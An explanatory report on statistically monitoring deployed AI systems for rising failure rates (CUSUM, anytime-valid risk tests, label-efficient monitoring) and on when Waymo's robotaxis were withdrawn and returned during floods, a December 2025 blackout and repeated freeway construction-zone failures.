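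Operators get no advance warning of some bad conditions. If a city changes how it marks construction zones, the first sign may be that self-driving cars fail in them more often. Suppose the cars normally fail in 1 of every 1,000 encounters with a construction zone, and the operator wants to know quickly if the rate rises to 5 in 1,000.

The standard tool is the cumulative sum, or CUSUM, which Page introduced in the 1950s. It keeps a running score $S$ that starts at zero and changes after each encounter $t$:

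$$S_t = \max(0,\; S_{t-1} + w_t), \qquad w_t = \begin{cases}\ln(r_1/r_0) & \text{after a failure}\\ \ln\dfrac{1-r_1}{1-r_0} & \text{after a success}\end{cases}$$

Here $r_0$ is the normal failure rate, 0.001, and $r_1$ is the raised one, 0.005. Each failure adds 1.61 to the score and each success subtracts 0.004, so about 400 successes cancel one failure. Because the score can't fall below zero, a long record of successes can't offset a later run of failures.

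The alarm sounds when $S$ reaches a threshold $h$, which means the recent record is at least $e^h$ times more likely under the raised rate than under the normal rate. A higher $h$ means fewer false alarms but a longer delay. *Change Detection with the Kernel Cumulative Sum Algorithm* (2019) gives a lower bound of $e^h$ encounters on the average time to a false alarm. To keep false alarms to an average of at most one per 100,000 encounters, $h$ can therefore be set to $\ln(100{,}000)$, or about 11.5.

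Once the rate has risen, the score gains on average

$$D = 0.005 \times 1.609 - 0.995 \times 0.00401 \approx 0.00406$$

per encounter. Statisticians call $D$ the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two rates. The score takes roughly $h/D$, or 2,800 encounters, to reach 11.5, and about 14 failures happen in that time. A fleet that meets 400 construction zones a day would take a week to sound the alarm.

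The size of the rise affects detection time far more than the false-alarm limit does. By the same calculation, a rise from 1 to 2 per 1,000 would take about 30,000 encounters to detect. Small rises are also slow to detect in hospitals. In *The CUSUM chart method as a tool for continuous monitoring*, a chart of newborns in poor condition took an average of 710 births to detect a rise from 6 to 9 per 1,000 among first-time mothers, and gave a false alarm every 1,730 births on average.

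No detection method can eliminate the delay. *Asymptotically Optimal Change Detection for Unnormalized Pre- and Post-Change Distributions* (2024) cites a 1986 proof by Moustakides that CUSUM is exactly optimal by a standard worst-case measure of delay. *Multi-stream Quickest Change Detection* (2026) states that the average delay of any procedure is at least the logarithm of the false-alarm interval, divided by $D$. This limit is a first-order approximation, accurate only when false alarms are extremely rare.

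For a limit of one false alarm per 100,000 encounters, the approximation is much too cautious. The bound $e^h$ is only the minimum interval between false alarms. At $h = 11.5$, the true interval is, by a rough calculation, tens of millions of encounters. An operator that can accept one false alarm per 100,000 can set $h$ about half as high.

Bourke (2021) calculated the delays numerically in *CUSUM design for detection of event-rate increases for a Poisson process*. Bourke counted the failures between false alarms, so 100,000 encounters at the normal rate correspond to 100 failures. The last column below gives the delays for a fivefold rise in the failure rate that starts at a random moment.

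| One false alarm per | $h$ from the simple bound | Delay, first-order | Failures before alarm, first-order | Failures before alarm, Bourke |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25,000 encounters | 10.1 | 2,500 encounters | 12 | 3.9 |
| 100,000 encounters | 11.5 | 2,800 encounters | 14 | 5.4 |
| 1,000,000 encounters | 13.8 | 3,400 encounters | 17 | 8.1 |

A well-tuned alarm goes off after about five failures, or roughly 1,100 encounters, instead of 14 failures. Cutting the false alarm rate from one per 100,000 encounters to one per million lets only about three more failures through.

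The operator can therefore set the false-alarm limit by weighing the harm from false alarms against the harm from slow detection. Suppose the fleet has $N$ encounters a year and a real rise comes once a year. If a false alarm is as bad as ten failures and comes once every $\gamma$ encounters, false alarms do as much harm as $10N/\gamma$ failures a year. The delay in detecting the real rise lets through about $\ln\gamma$ extra failures, plus a constant. The total harm is lowest when $\gamma = 10N$, or one false alarm every ten years. If a false alarm is only as bad as one failure, the operator should accept one a year.

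These calculations assume that failures occur independently. Bourke found that a chart designed to give a false alarm every 100 failures gave one every 20 when the gaps between failures were much more uneven than in the usual random pattern, with many short gaps and a few very long ones. Failures in a storm are likely to cluster like this, so an operator should test the threshold on its own records before relying on it.

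### A CUSUM in real use

Outside AI, *Statistical Framework for Planning a Shelf Life Program with Binary Performance Data* (Crowder, 2023) describes a chart for an expensive electronic part made for the US nuclear weapons complex. Staff inspect every part, and the best defect rate they can expect is 0.5%. They wanted at least a 50% chance of inspecting 8,000 parts at that rate without a false alarm.

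Crowder set the chart to signal an alarm after roughly four failures within 95 parts. On past data, the chart showed a problem near part 1,800, where four failures fell within 61 parts. The problem didn't last, and the overall defect rate was only 0.2%. The plant has since adopted the chart for current production.

Crowder also shows that the delay can vary widely. If the defect rate doubled to 1%, the chart would take a median of 881 parts to signal. In the fastest 5% of cases it would signal within 172 parts, but in the slowest 5% it would take at least 3,500, so an operator that plans around the median will sometimes wait four times as long.

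### Checking a live system every day

To use CUSUM, an operator has to choose a specific raised error rate to detect. The operator may prefer to test every day whether the error rate has risen by more than some tolerance. An ordinary statistical test isn't suitable for this, because each check adds another chance of a false alarm. Twenty independent checks, each with a 5% chance of a false alarm, have a 64% chance of producing at least one. Daily checks on accumulating data reuse earlier data, so the chance would be lower than 64%, but it would still rise with each check.

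Podkopaev and Ramdas (2021), in *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, designed a test that stays valid however often the operator looks. It works in three steps:

1. From labelled data collected in normal conditions, calculate an upper bound $U$ on the model's usual error rate.
2. As labelled cases arrive from the live system, keep updating a lower bound $L_t$ on its average error rate. This bound is wide enough to hold at every moment at once.
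3. Sound the alarm when $L_t > U + \varepsilon$, where $\varepsilon$ is the rise the operator will tolerate.

If the error rate never rises by more than $\varepsilon$, the probability of ever getting a false alarm stays below a limit the operator chose in advance. A CUSUM, by contrast, will give a false alarm if it runs for long enough.

The test is meant to ignore harmless shifts, which many drift detectors flag. Podkopaev and Ramdas trained a network on clean images of handwritten digits and then fed it distorted ones. Only moving the digit within the frame, which looks like the mildest distortion to a human, consistently raised the error rate by more than the 10-point tolerance. In another experiment, they added three levels of fog to photographs, and only the thickest was consistently harmful. An operator that withdrew the system at the first sign of fog would have lost service unnecessarily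 at the two lighter levels.

The weakness is that the average covers the whole period since monitoring began. Suppose a model makes errors in 1% of its first 1,000 cases and in 20% after that. With a tolerance of 5 points, the average must pass 6% to trigger an alarm, which takes about 360 more cases even if the operator knows the error rates perfectly. Podkopaev and Ramdas describe a remedy: start a new test at every time point and stop when any of them gives an alarm. That turns the test into a change detector, which, like CUSUM, will occasionally give false alarms.

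### Getting by with fewer labels

All these methods need true labels, which are often late or expensive. *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (2025) recommends carefully choosing which cases to label and explicitly reporting the decision thresholds.

Another model can supply some of the missing labels. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (Zhang, Cai and colleagues, 2026) uses a second model to grade many cases and a few true labels to correct its grading. Suppose the second model marks 8% of 1,500 chatbot answers as wrong. On 100 answers that people have also checked, it marks 8 as wrong but people find 11 wrong. The corrected estimate is 8% plus the 3-point difference, or 11%. This estimate is unbiased even if the second model grades poorly, but the alarm comes earlier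 if it grades well.

In the tests, each step had one true label and 15 unlabelled cases. On images with gradually increasing noise, the average error rate passed the limit at step 600. The combined method gave the alarm at about step 760 and a test using only true labels at about step 800, while a method using no labels gave no alarm during the experiment. On a language model answering questions, the error rate passed the limit at step 280, and the combined method gave the alarm at about step 500, compared with about step 530 for the test using only true labels. These gains are modest, and detection still depended mostly on the true labels. The default setting also allowed a false-alarm probability of up to 25%, which is too high for an alarm that stops a service automatically.

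Other methods use no labels from the live system. *Reliably Detecting Model Failures in Deployment Without Labels* (2025) introduces D3M, which tracks disagreement among sampled versions of a model without retraining it. *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (2026) estimates a model's current performance and how much accuracy each candidate repair would recover, which could help an operator decide what to do after an alarm. Like any monitor without labels, both methods can miss real drift, so they are better for deciding which cases to label first than for confirming that a model is still reliable.

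### Disputed values, rare disasters and known defects

People will disagree about $a$, $b$ and $K$. The company loses the fares, while other road users bear much of the risk. Waymo's comparison of its crash record with human drivers' is evidence about $b$ but not much about $a$, which depends on what happens in the flood.

The parties can still use the rule to find out when their disagreement matters. Suppose they put $a$ anywhere from 20 to 200, $b$ from 0 to 2 and $K$ from 2 to 8. The lowest threshold anyone could defend is then 1% and the highest is about 45%. They should all agree to stop if the chance of flooding is 60%, and to run if it is 0.5%. Someone has to choose whose values to use only when the chance is between 1% and about 45%, and it is better to make that choice before the storm.

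Rare, severe harms are harder to handle. If the rate of a fatal failure rose from 1 to 5 per 10 million encounters, a CUSUM would raise the alarm only after about five deaths and nearly 11 million encounters. Operators should not wait that long. They can instead count more frequent warning signs, such as cars that enter shallow water and get out again, but they then have to judge how often such events would end in a death.

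The expected-harm rule can include such disasters, because $a$ is an average over everything that might happen in the flood. If a death counts as 100,000 units and the fleet has a 1 in 2,000 chance of causing one in an hour of flooding, that risk alone makes $a$ equal to 50. If the chance is instead 1 in 200, $a$ is 500 and the threshold falls from 10% to 1%. It would take hundreds of flooded hours to distinguish these two rates by counting deaths, so the estimate has to come from engineering tests and judgement.

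Planning for the worst case and ignoring the probabilities gives little guidance unless the operator first decides which disasters are likely enough to count, because every car can kill someone on a dry road too, and so can the human driver who replaces it. A more workable version of worst-case planning uses the highest credible value of $a$.

A more basic objection is that a company that knows its cars fail in floodwater has a duty to keep them out of it, however good their average record. The people hurt in the flood aren't the people who were spared a crash in dry weather. The rule is partly consistent with this objection. When the flood is certain, $p$ is 1 and $b$ drops out of the calculation, so the company should withdraw the cars whenever $a$ is greater than $K$, regardless of their record on dry roads.

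The disagreement is about uncertain cases. Many people would refuse to weigh injuries against fares or convenience. They can set $K$ to zero, which lowers the threshold in the worked example from 10% to 2%. A threshold below 2% would trade some injuries for others. At a 1% chance of flooding, an hour of running adds 0.5 units of expected harm from flooding but avoids 0.99 units on dry roads, so stopping would leave more people hurt overall.

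Someone could defend that stop by arguing that a company is more responsible for harm from a defect it knows about than for crashes that human drivers cause. This moral view is coherent, and an operator can apply it by giving extra weight to $a$, but it should be open about the extra injuries it expects as a result. If the operator can't show that its system is safer than the substitute in normal conditions, it should set $b$ to zero. Then the only reason to keep running through a small risk of flooding is the value of the service.

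## How do robotaxi operators pull back from storms, floods and blackouts?

Any threshold for stopping service works only if a signal arrives before the flooding. Early on Christmas Day 2025, the National Weather Service issued a flash flood warning for the San Francisco Bay Area, and Waymo paused its service there, citing the warning's "critical severity" in a statement quoted in KTVU's *Waymo pauses San Francisco service amid severe weather*. Service returned the same day, according to Guessing Headlights' *Another Week, Another Pause*. In Atlanta five months later, Waymo's cars were still driving when the streets flooded.

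### San Antonio and the April restriction

Waymo's flood problems in 2026 began in San Antonio. EVwire's *Waymo recalls 3791 robotaxis* reported that an empty car entered high water near McCullough Avenue in April and had to be recovered. The car that slowed but still drove into floodwater on 20 April was therefore the second to enter high water that month. The water carried it into a creek, according to TTNews' *Waymo Halts Robotaxi Service in 5 Cities Over Flood Risk*, but Waymo's report to NHTSA omits this.

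The chronology in that federal report starts on 20 April and leaves out the earlier car. Waymo made its first restriction within a day of 20 April, but the delay was one day to almost three weeks longer if counted from the earlier event. The earlier car may have been on a slower road, in which case Waymo could reasonably have seen that event as a different problem.

Waymo applied the restriction on flood-prone, higher-speed roads to all 3,791 affected cars the same day. It could act that quickly because changing maps and weather controls takes much less time than teaching a car to judge water depth.

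In San Antonio, Waymo stopped carrying passengers in late April. It kept running in the other cities under the narrower restriction. The cars there had the same weakness as the one in the creek, so their safety in a flood depended on Waymo keeping them away from the water.

NHTSA replied to Waymo's recall report on 11 May in *ADS Software May Allow Vehicle to Drive onto a Flooded Roadway* (2026). The agency dated the report to 1 May instead of 6 May and told Waymo that it still had to describe a final remedy in an amended report. No amended report appears to have become public by 5 December 2026. As far as the public record shows, the interim restriction is still the only remedy under recall 26E026.

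### Why the restriction failed in Atlanta

On 20 May 2026, more than two inches of rain fell on Atlanta during the afternoon rush, according to AJC's *Waymo resumes robotaxi service in Atlanta after flash flood pause* (2026). An empty Waymo car drove onto a flooded street in Midtown and stopped there for about an hour until someone recovered it. Waymo said the storm had "temporarily waylaid" a handful of its other cars.

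The Next Web's *Waymo's robotaxis keep driving into floods* blames a software patch Waymo had sent out less than two weeks earlier, but according to Waymo's chronology, the cars had been under the restriction for a full month.

Waymo uses National Weather Service alerts to guide its plans, but the car reached the flooded road before the service had issued any, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Suspends Service in Atlanta as Robotaxis Stumped by Floods* (2026). Tolomia adds that there was no flash flood watch (conditions favour flooding), warning (flooding is imminent or under way) or advisory (less serious flooding). The warning came only after the heavy rain had begun. A restriction triggered only by alerts can't protect a car from a street that floods before the alert is issued.

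Waymo's explanation is incomplete, because alerts were only one of the signals it used. The company told the BBC that it was also following forecasts and live weather, so those didn't get the cars off the road in time either.

The restriction may also have been too narrow. It applied to higher-speed roads, so if the Midtown street had a low speed limit, the cars might still have been allowed on it even after a timely warning. The restriction also did not fix the cars' own response to water, which Waymo had just told the government was defective. Once a car got past the weather controls, that response was its only protection.

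An operator could withdraw its cars somewhat sooner by using faster signals, such as rainfall radar or a report of standing water from one of its own cars. But if it waited for a car's report, it would still lose that car, and if it suspended service at a low rainfall threshold, it would shut down on many stormy afternoons when the streets stay passable.

### How far the May pauses spread

News reports disagree about how many cities lost service, partly because they were published at different stages of events. The Claims Journal report, dated 22 May, describes Atlanta as the second city, after San Antonio. *Waymo robotaxis' weather challenges prompt service pause in four cities* (Alvarez, 2026), published the same day, adds Dallas and Houston. TTNews also includes Austin among the cities that Waymo paused on 21 May, for a total of five, and The Next Web lists the same five. Semafor's *Waymo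 suspends services in six US cities after flooding* (2026) puts the count at six by 25 May but doesn't name the cities. The best-supported figure for 21 May is five, out of the 11 cities where Waymo then sold rides.

Waymo paused service in San Antonio and Atlanta after its cars had entered water. The newer Texas pauses were precautions against storms forecast from Friday 22 May, as AP's *Waymo pauses driverless car service in Atlanta and Texas* (2026) explains. So within about a day of the Atlanta failure, Waymo was willing to stop on a forecast alone, at least in a state where it had recently lost a car.

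Waymo resumed service in Atlanta on Wednesday 27 May, after a pause of about a week. It said riders could now use the service again in every city where it had been paused, so the San Antonio pause lasted roughly a month. The cars returned without a final remedy, which Amy Witherite, a personal injury lawyer, told AJC was premature.

Waymo couldn't simply keep its cars parked until it had a permanent fix. Bryant Walker Smith, a law professor at the University of South Carolina, told TTNews that a pause was right in the short term, but that a robotaxi service eventually has to work in bad weather because everyone else does. Smith also thought Waymo needed more data on floods, probably from a lot of driving, some of it with a human in control. Waymo gathers very little of that data if it always takes its cars off the road before it rains.

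### Two Bay Area stops in one week

Waymo tracked the storm of 18 November 2026 and reduced its fleet in advance, according to The Machine Record's *Waymo suspended its Bay Area robotaxi service on Nov. 18, 2026*, an entry in a register of robot incidents. The company kept the rest of the cars running.

By about 10:20 a.m., water spouting from manholes had flooded two lanes of Oak Street, beside Golden Gate Park's Panhandle. A Waymo car stopped in front of the water and blocked one of the few lanes other drivers could still use (Barmann, 2026, *Waymo Blocks Traffic on Flooded Oak Street*). The person who filmed it complained that the car was blocking the shallowest lane. Another Waymo car broke down at Bayshore Boulevard and Industrial Street.

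At about the same time, passenger Edward Frazer posted a video from a car that had not finished the few-mile trip from North Beach to Mission Bay after an hour and a half. The car had pulled over about ten times as it encountered flooded streets, and Frazer could no longer reach support. If his account is accurate, the trip began at about 8:50, and Waymo had evidence of trouble well before the Oak Street video spread.

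Waymo paused its robotaxi service at about 11 a.m. for the rest of the day. The pause covered San Francisco, the Peninsula and the South Bay, and came a day after state regulators had barred the company's cars from California freeways, according to Focal News' *Waymo Halts Robotaxi Service Across Bay Area as Powerful Storm Floods Streets* (2026).

Cutting the fleet was a reasonable first step, but it reduces some harms more than others. Halving the number of cars on the road roughly halves the number of passengers at risk of ending up in water. Traffic jams don't fall in proportion, because one car in the wrong lane can hold up a whole street.

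The Oak Street car avoided the San Antonio failure by stopping in front of the water instead of driving in. Stopping is much safer for anyone inside, but it is worse for other drivers if the water is shallow enough to cross or the car is in the only lane they can use. An operator that makes its cars more cautious about floods should therefore expect more blocked streets, unless it also gives the cars somewhere better to wait.

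Human drivers had trouble that morning too. At about 10:35, firefighters reported rescuing two people from cars in floodwater at Alemany and Bayshore boulevards. Nobody seems to have published the figures needed to fairly compare Waymo's record in the storm with that of human drivers on the same streets.

Waymo stopped much earlier for the next storm, at 4 a.m. on Monday 23 November. Mayor Daniel Lurie and other officials had asked people to avoid nonessential travel. *SF mayor says Waymo agrees to pause service Monday ahead of storm* (St. Clair, 2026) reports that Lurie said Waymo had "agreed" to stop, which suggests that the city had at least discussed it with the company. Waymo called the decision proactive, and Lurie thanked the company for "their decision" in a message that ABC News quotes. These accounts don't show whether the mayor asked for the pause or welcomed one that Waymo had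 already chosen.

The early stop made Waymo's cars unavailable on the day Mayor Lurie most wanted people to travel. In the same message, he urged people to use Monday for errands and holiday travel, since a storm was due on Tuesday and the highest tides would come on Tuesday and Wednesday. Stopping on Monday morning was defensible, because forecasters expected some tidal flooding from that day. But Waymo might have preserved many of Monday's trips by suspending service only on low-lying streets during the day and everywhere that night, provided it could identify those streets correctly.

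In return, Waymo could get its cars off the roads in an orderly way. Few people want a taxi at 4 a.m., and the cars can drive themselves to a depot while the streets are still dry. If a fleet stops at 11 a.m. during a flood, its cars may have passengers on board and water on the route back to the depot.

As of 23 November, Waymo had not said when it would resume service, according to KFYI's *Waymo Pauses San Francisco Service Due To King Tides* (2026), so it is unclear how long the pause lasted or how many hours without flooding it included.

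### The blackout of December 2025

On Saturday 20 December 2025, a fire at a substation owned by PG&E, the regional electricity company, cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco and turned off traffic lights across the city. Waymo had no forecast of the outage.

Waymo had designed its cars to treat dark traffic lights as four-way stops. But sometimes a car would request confirmation from a remote worker before proceeding, and it would wait at the junction for an answer. Waymo's blog post *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that the company's cars crossed more than 7,000 dark junctions that day. Waymo had introduced the confirmation step as a precaution when the fleet was smaller, and it had worked in smaller outages. This time so many cars sent requests at once that a backlog formed.

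Waymo (2026) gave more exact figures in a later filing with the California Public Utilities Commission, which regulates paid robotaxi rides. Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 of its cars spent some time in the affected area. They made 1,593 stops of at least two minutes in which, by the commission's definition, the car could not proceed without outside help. At most 829 different cars stalled, so SFCTA, the county transportation authority, was giving the number of stops when it wrote that over 1,500 robotaxis had stalled.

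Even the number of stops is an imperfect measure of the problem. Waymo pointed out that some stops had ordinary causes, such as a crowded merge, and that remote help may not always have been necessary. In more than 96% of stops, the car eventually drove on by itself. People had to retrieve the car in the rest, and SFCTA counted at least 63 such cases. Some of those cars had already parked out of the way of traffic.

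The city's account is in SFMTA's *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026), which the agency prepared with the fire, police and emergency management departments. Combining it with Waymo's filing gives this sequence:

| Time | What happened |
|---|---|
| 12:00 p.m. | First traffic lights go dark; Waymo reports no notable problems for the next few hours |
| 2:20 p.m. | The first fire crew to reach the burning substation finds a Waymo car blocking traffic and has to move it |
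| About 3 p.m. | Waymo starts recalling some cars because its own facilities have lost power |
| About 5 p.m. | Requests to remote workers rise far above normal |
| 5:14 p.m. | The city sends out an ambulance, which then meets a disabled Waymo car |
| 5:28 p.m. | City staff first call Waymo's hotline about the ambulance |
| 5:55 p.m. | Waymo suspends rides; city staff call again to ask when its crew will arrive |
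| 6 to 8 p.m. | The city receives more reports about robotaxis than at any other time that day |
| 3:51 p.m., Sunday | Waymo announces that service is resuming |

Waymo took about 55 minutes to suspend the service after the surge in requests, and streets stayed blocked after that. Between 2 p.m. and midnight, the city recorded 42 separate incidents involving driverless cars, compared with six on the previous Saturday, and the reports peaked after the suspension. Suspending the service can stop new rides immediately, but hundreds of cars still need somewhere to go.

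In one case, an ambulance arrived 40 minutes late. In another, while firefighters were responding to a blaze near Grant Avenue, the city sent robotaxi companies two electronic messages telling them to keep their cars out of the area. A Waymo car still blocked one of the fire units, and 21 minutes after the first message, a dispatcher was on hold with Waymo's hotline. Orders to avoid an area can redirect cars that are still moving, but they do little about a car that has already stalled there.

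Dispatchers made 31 calls to that hotline between about 3 and 8 p.m., spending more than two and a half hours on the phone, most of it on hold. One employee's call lasted 53 minutes. Stalled Waymo cars also blocked seven public transport vehicles, delaying one by 41 minutes.

The city is cautious about what these records prove, because its staff keep them to run emergency services and it is hard to separate disruption caused by robotaxis from disruption caused by the outage. The three fire department incidents are the firmest evidence, since each record identifies a particular car in the way. The one at 2:20 p.m. came more than two hours before Waymo says its backlog began. It was an early warning from outside the company, though one blocked crew didn't prove there was a citywide problem.

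Waymo announced on Sunday afternoon that rides were resuming, almost 22 hours after the suspension, Mission Local reported. The company kept its cars out of the limited areas that still had no power. It could have done the same on Saturday if it had recognised early enough that the blackout was a danger to its fleet.

### What Waymo changed

Waymo has since added an internal alert that goes off when requests about dead traffic lights surge. If the alert had existed on 20 December, it might have saved most of the 55 minutes. It wouldn't have helped the fire crew at the substation, who reached the blocked street before the surge.

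The company can now also mark a region as having a blackout. Chinmay Jain, a product director at Waymo, told a city hearing in March 2026 that cars in such a region no longer need to contact remote workers at dark traffic lights (Wang, 2026, *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage*). This removes many of the requests that caused the backlog, but it also means that no person checks the car's judgement at those junctions. Waymo can cite the thousands of dark junctions its cars crossed in December, but it hasn't said how many of those crossings needed a remote worker's help.

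The fix is also specific to traffic lights. A flood or an earthquake would raise other questions, and Waymo would need enough remote staff to answer them. At the March hearing, Waymo described more training for its emergency hotline staff and a system for handling the most urgent problems first. It declined to disclose the ratio of remote workers to cars, or how long its stalled cars had obstructed traffic, so outsiders can't calculate how large a surge it could now handle. Frazer couldn't reach support during the November flood, which is a reason for concern, though passenger support and remote driving assistance are separate services.

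### Where a stopped car can go

When conditions are too bad for a robotaxi to keep driving passengers, it still needs somewhere to go, and those conditions may have blocked the route. A fallback is therefore harder to arrange for a robotaxi than for a chatbot, which can be switched off without leaving a vehicle in the road.

Stopping in its lane is the quickest option for a robotaxi, but the worst for everyone else. Pulling over is better, but the car has to find a free, dry space at the kerb. Returning to a depot takes it off the street, provided the car can get there and the depot is working. The December blackout hit Waymo's facilities as well as the streets. If none of these options works, someone has to retrieve the car, often through the traffic jam it is helping to cause.

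During the blackout, Waymo told its cars to pull over and park, and then brought them back to its depots in waves. Sending them all at once would have added to the congestion, but returning them in waves is slow. In a hypothetical case, if a company's depots can together admit five cars a minute, a fleet of 800 needs two hours and 40 minutes to get inside. If 60 of those cars need retrieval, and ten crews take 45 minutes for each one, the last car leaves the street after four and a half hours. An operator therefore has to plan how to carry out a withdrawal as well as how to decide on one.

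Both methods need a working connection to the car. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) notes that the December outage also knocked out mobile phone networks. A car that has lost its connection can't request confirmation or receive a message that its region has a blackout. An operator could reduce this risk by giving every car a standing instruction, such as to finish crossing the junction and park at the first safe place if it loses contact for more than a minute. The car would have to carry out this instruction without a remote worker, so the result would depend on how well its software handles the conditions that caused the trouble.

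Passengers also need a fallback when the car can't proceed. Waymo tells them to stay seated with their belts on, though they may use their own judgement and get out. Its support staff contact them when the car detects that the trip has been interrupted. Staying in the car is good advice in a traffic jam but could be dangerous in rising water, and a passenger who can't reach support will have to decide alone whether to leave.

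At the hearing, city officials and Waymo agreed that companies rely too much on police officers and firefighters to move their cars. San Francisco wants state regulators to require companies to have emergency plans that grow with the size of their fleets, and to test those plans with local agencies. A larger fleet could do far more harm in a worse disaster, so the case for these plans doesn't depend on how much harm the December stalls did. Philip Koopman, who studies the safety of automated vehicles, warned in Mexico Business News' *California Probes Waymo Robotaxi Stalls After SF Power Outage* that thousands of robotaxis stopping together would be a problem. Missy Cummings of George Mason University argued in Insurance Journal's *Waymo's San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025) that the outage showed a need to regulate remote assistance.

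Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, said that the blackout had not affected the company's robotaxis. CBT News' *Waymo resumes robotaxi service in San Francisco after blackout disruptions* points out that Tesla's ride service in the city had a human driver in every car. Musk's statement is therefore evidence for the value of having a driver as a fallback, but little evidence of how Tesla's software would have managed alone.

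Baidu, the Chinese company that runs the Apollo Go robotaxi service, had a failure closer to Waymo's. In April 2026, more than a hundred of its cars stopped in traffic in Wuhan during a mass outage of the service. No storm or citywide blackout was reported. Robotaxi companies therefore need a way to clear their cars from the road even when the weather is dry and the traffic lights are working.

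## When may a withdrawn system return to service?

When an operator has withdrawn its self-driving cars because of a storm, the decision to return them depends mostly on the condition of the streets. The cars haven't changed and their record on dry roads still applies, so the operator only has to establish that the water has gone. On Christmas Day 2025, Waymo could restart in San Francisco within hours without changing its software.

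Freeway construction is different because lane closures will keep happening. An operator whose cars drive into closed lanes gains nothing by waiting, so it has to change the cars or keep them off freeways. But changing the cars makes their past driving record weaker evidence of how they will perform, since new software may handle closures better and something else worse.

Waymo's return to Atlanta in May 2026 was partly of each type. The rain had passed, but the cars still had the flood defect.

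### Restarting after a storm

An operator can use its stopping rule to decide when to restart, but it should set a lower threshold for restarting so that it doesn't repeatedly return the system to service and withdraw it again. In the earlier worked example, the operator withdraws the cars when the chance of flooding passes about 10%. Suppose the chance has since fallen to 8%. Running the service is then better than keeping the cars parked, but only by 0.92 units an hour. If there is an even chance that the forecast will worsen and force another stop, and each stop does 10 units of harm, the expected harm is 5 units, which takes more than five hours of service to offset.

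It also needs evidence from the ground, because a forecast shows when the rain should end and not when the drains will clear.

### The freeway returns of 2026

According to Waymo's amended recall report to NHTSA, dated 2 July 2026, the company's Field Safety Committee restricted freeway driving after six cars drove past ramp-closure signs in Phoenix on 11 and 19 April. The restriction was to last until "operational mitigations" were in place, including better awareness of closures. The report doesn't give the date it ended or the freeways it covered. On 18 May, four weeks after this first restriction, seven cars on Bay Area freeways drove between cones into lanes with active construction. The restriction was therefore not protecting those cars by that date, and it may never have done so.

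The committee restricted freeway driving again on 19 May, two days before the date in news reports. This time the condition for returning was stricter, because Waymo had to identify and address the root causes. Its Safety Board asked for more information on 1 June, and on 8 June it decided to recall 3,871 cars.

Waymo began installing new software on 16 June, began resuming freeway driving on 25 June, and finished updating every car capable of driverless operation by 29 June. The update made the cars better at recognizing construction zones, gave those zones more priority over other hazards, and made a car slow down when it detected it might be in one. Waymo also improved its handling of planned closures and made remote workers better able to help a car that had entered a zone.

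Passengers had to wait for freeway rides until about 29 July, when *Waymos are starting to run on freeways again* (Holt, 2026) was published. The rides resumed first in Phoenix, with the Bay Area and Los Angeles due to follow within days (Barmann, 2026, *Waymos Set to Return to SF Freeways Following Mishaps, Recall*). The most likely explanation for the gap of almost five weeks is that Waymo first drove the freeways without paying passengers, though neither the federal report nor the news accounts confirm this.

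### The failures come back

On 5 November, three Waymo cars entered an active construction closure on US 101 near Burlingame, south of San Francisco. The next day, another Waymo tried to get past California Highway Patrol vehicles that were running a traffic break, in which police slow all the traffic behind them. Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* describes footage of an officer swerving in front of the car to make it slow down.

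California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which can restrict the permits it issues, barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways on 11 November. The order became public on 17 November. It applies to both the deployment permit and the driverless-testing permit (*DMV Grounds Waymo Robotaxis on California Freeways, Including LA*, 2026). The department called the cars an "imminent hazard to public safety". It told KQED that the incidents had followed earlier restrictions and corrective actions (*‘Hazard to Public Safety’*, 2026).

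Waymo also stopped freeway rides in Phoenix, Miami and Austin, where California has no authority. Potter says this pause came days after the order, but a Waymo spokesperson said it began on 11 November, the day of the order, in ABC News' *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California* (2026). If the spokesperson is right, the company acted in every market at once, and the public learned of it six days later.

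Waymo described the episodes as "largely isolated incidents" and pointed out that the US 101 entries caused no injuries or collisions. But on 19 November it filed two more recalls, one for closed freeway lanes and one for intersections where a person directs traffic. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports that they cover all 4,488 of its driverless cars. The Machine Record's *Waymo filed two NHTSA software recalls covering its robotaxis* cites a report of 3,871, but that is the figure from the June recall and is probably out of date.

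The closed-lane filing suggests that the problem extends beyond the Burlingame closure. Wilkins (2026), in *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles*, says the filing lists at least eight incidents between 1 October and 6 November. On 6 November Waymo updated its software to reduce the cars' exposure to closed lanes, but a few days later three more cars drove into a closure marked with cones. These three bring the total to 11 entries, the figure given in *Waymo Recall Covers 4,488 Robotaxis, and the Freeway Fix Isn't Ready Yet* (Hale, 2026).

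These dates conflict with the DMV's, which put the three cars near Burlingame on 5 November. Either one account has the wrong date, or three other cars failed after the update. A failure after 6 November would mean that Waymo's latest correction had lasted only a few days.

The number of entries alone doesn't show whether the June fix reduced the failure rate. Waymo recorded 13 entries in the five and a half weeks from 11 April to 18 May, and 11 in roughly six weeks that autumn, but the public record doesn't show how many closures the cars met in either period. If they met five times as many in the autumn, the fix had cut the failure rate by more than 80%. Cars were still driving among road workers after the fix, which was the DMV's objection.

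### Finding the cause and testing the fix

An operator can reduce failures without knowing why they happen, but it then has little idea which other cases its measures will cover. The Phoenix cars had missed signs at the ramps. The Bay Area cars were already on the freeway and crossed a line of cones from the next lane, so better awareness of ramp closures would have done little to stop them.

By June, Waymo had two explanations for why its cars had entered freeway construction zones in May. The software had put too much weight on avoiding other freeway hazards, had failed to recognise the construction zone, or both. The recall report joins the two with "and/or" and leaves the field for the cause blank. The software would need better perception if it had missed the cones, or different priorities if it had detected them and steered through anyway. Waymo changed both, which was sensible given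 the uncertainty.

The traffic break on 6 November shows how narrow a repair can be. The June software improved the cars' response to emergency vehicles when a car detected that it might be in a construction zone. Reports of the November incident mention no construction zone, so the improvement may not have been active.

Engineers can start testing a fix by replaying the 13 known entries in simulation. A car that still fails one of them isn't ready. Passing them all is much weaker evidence that the car is ready, because the engineers wrote the new software with those cases in mind. A better test is to use closures they didn't use during development, with different cone spacing, lighting and lane layouts.

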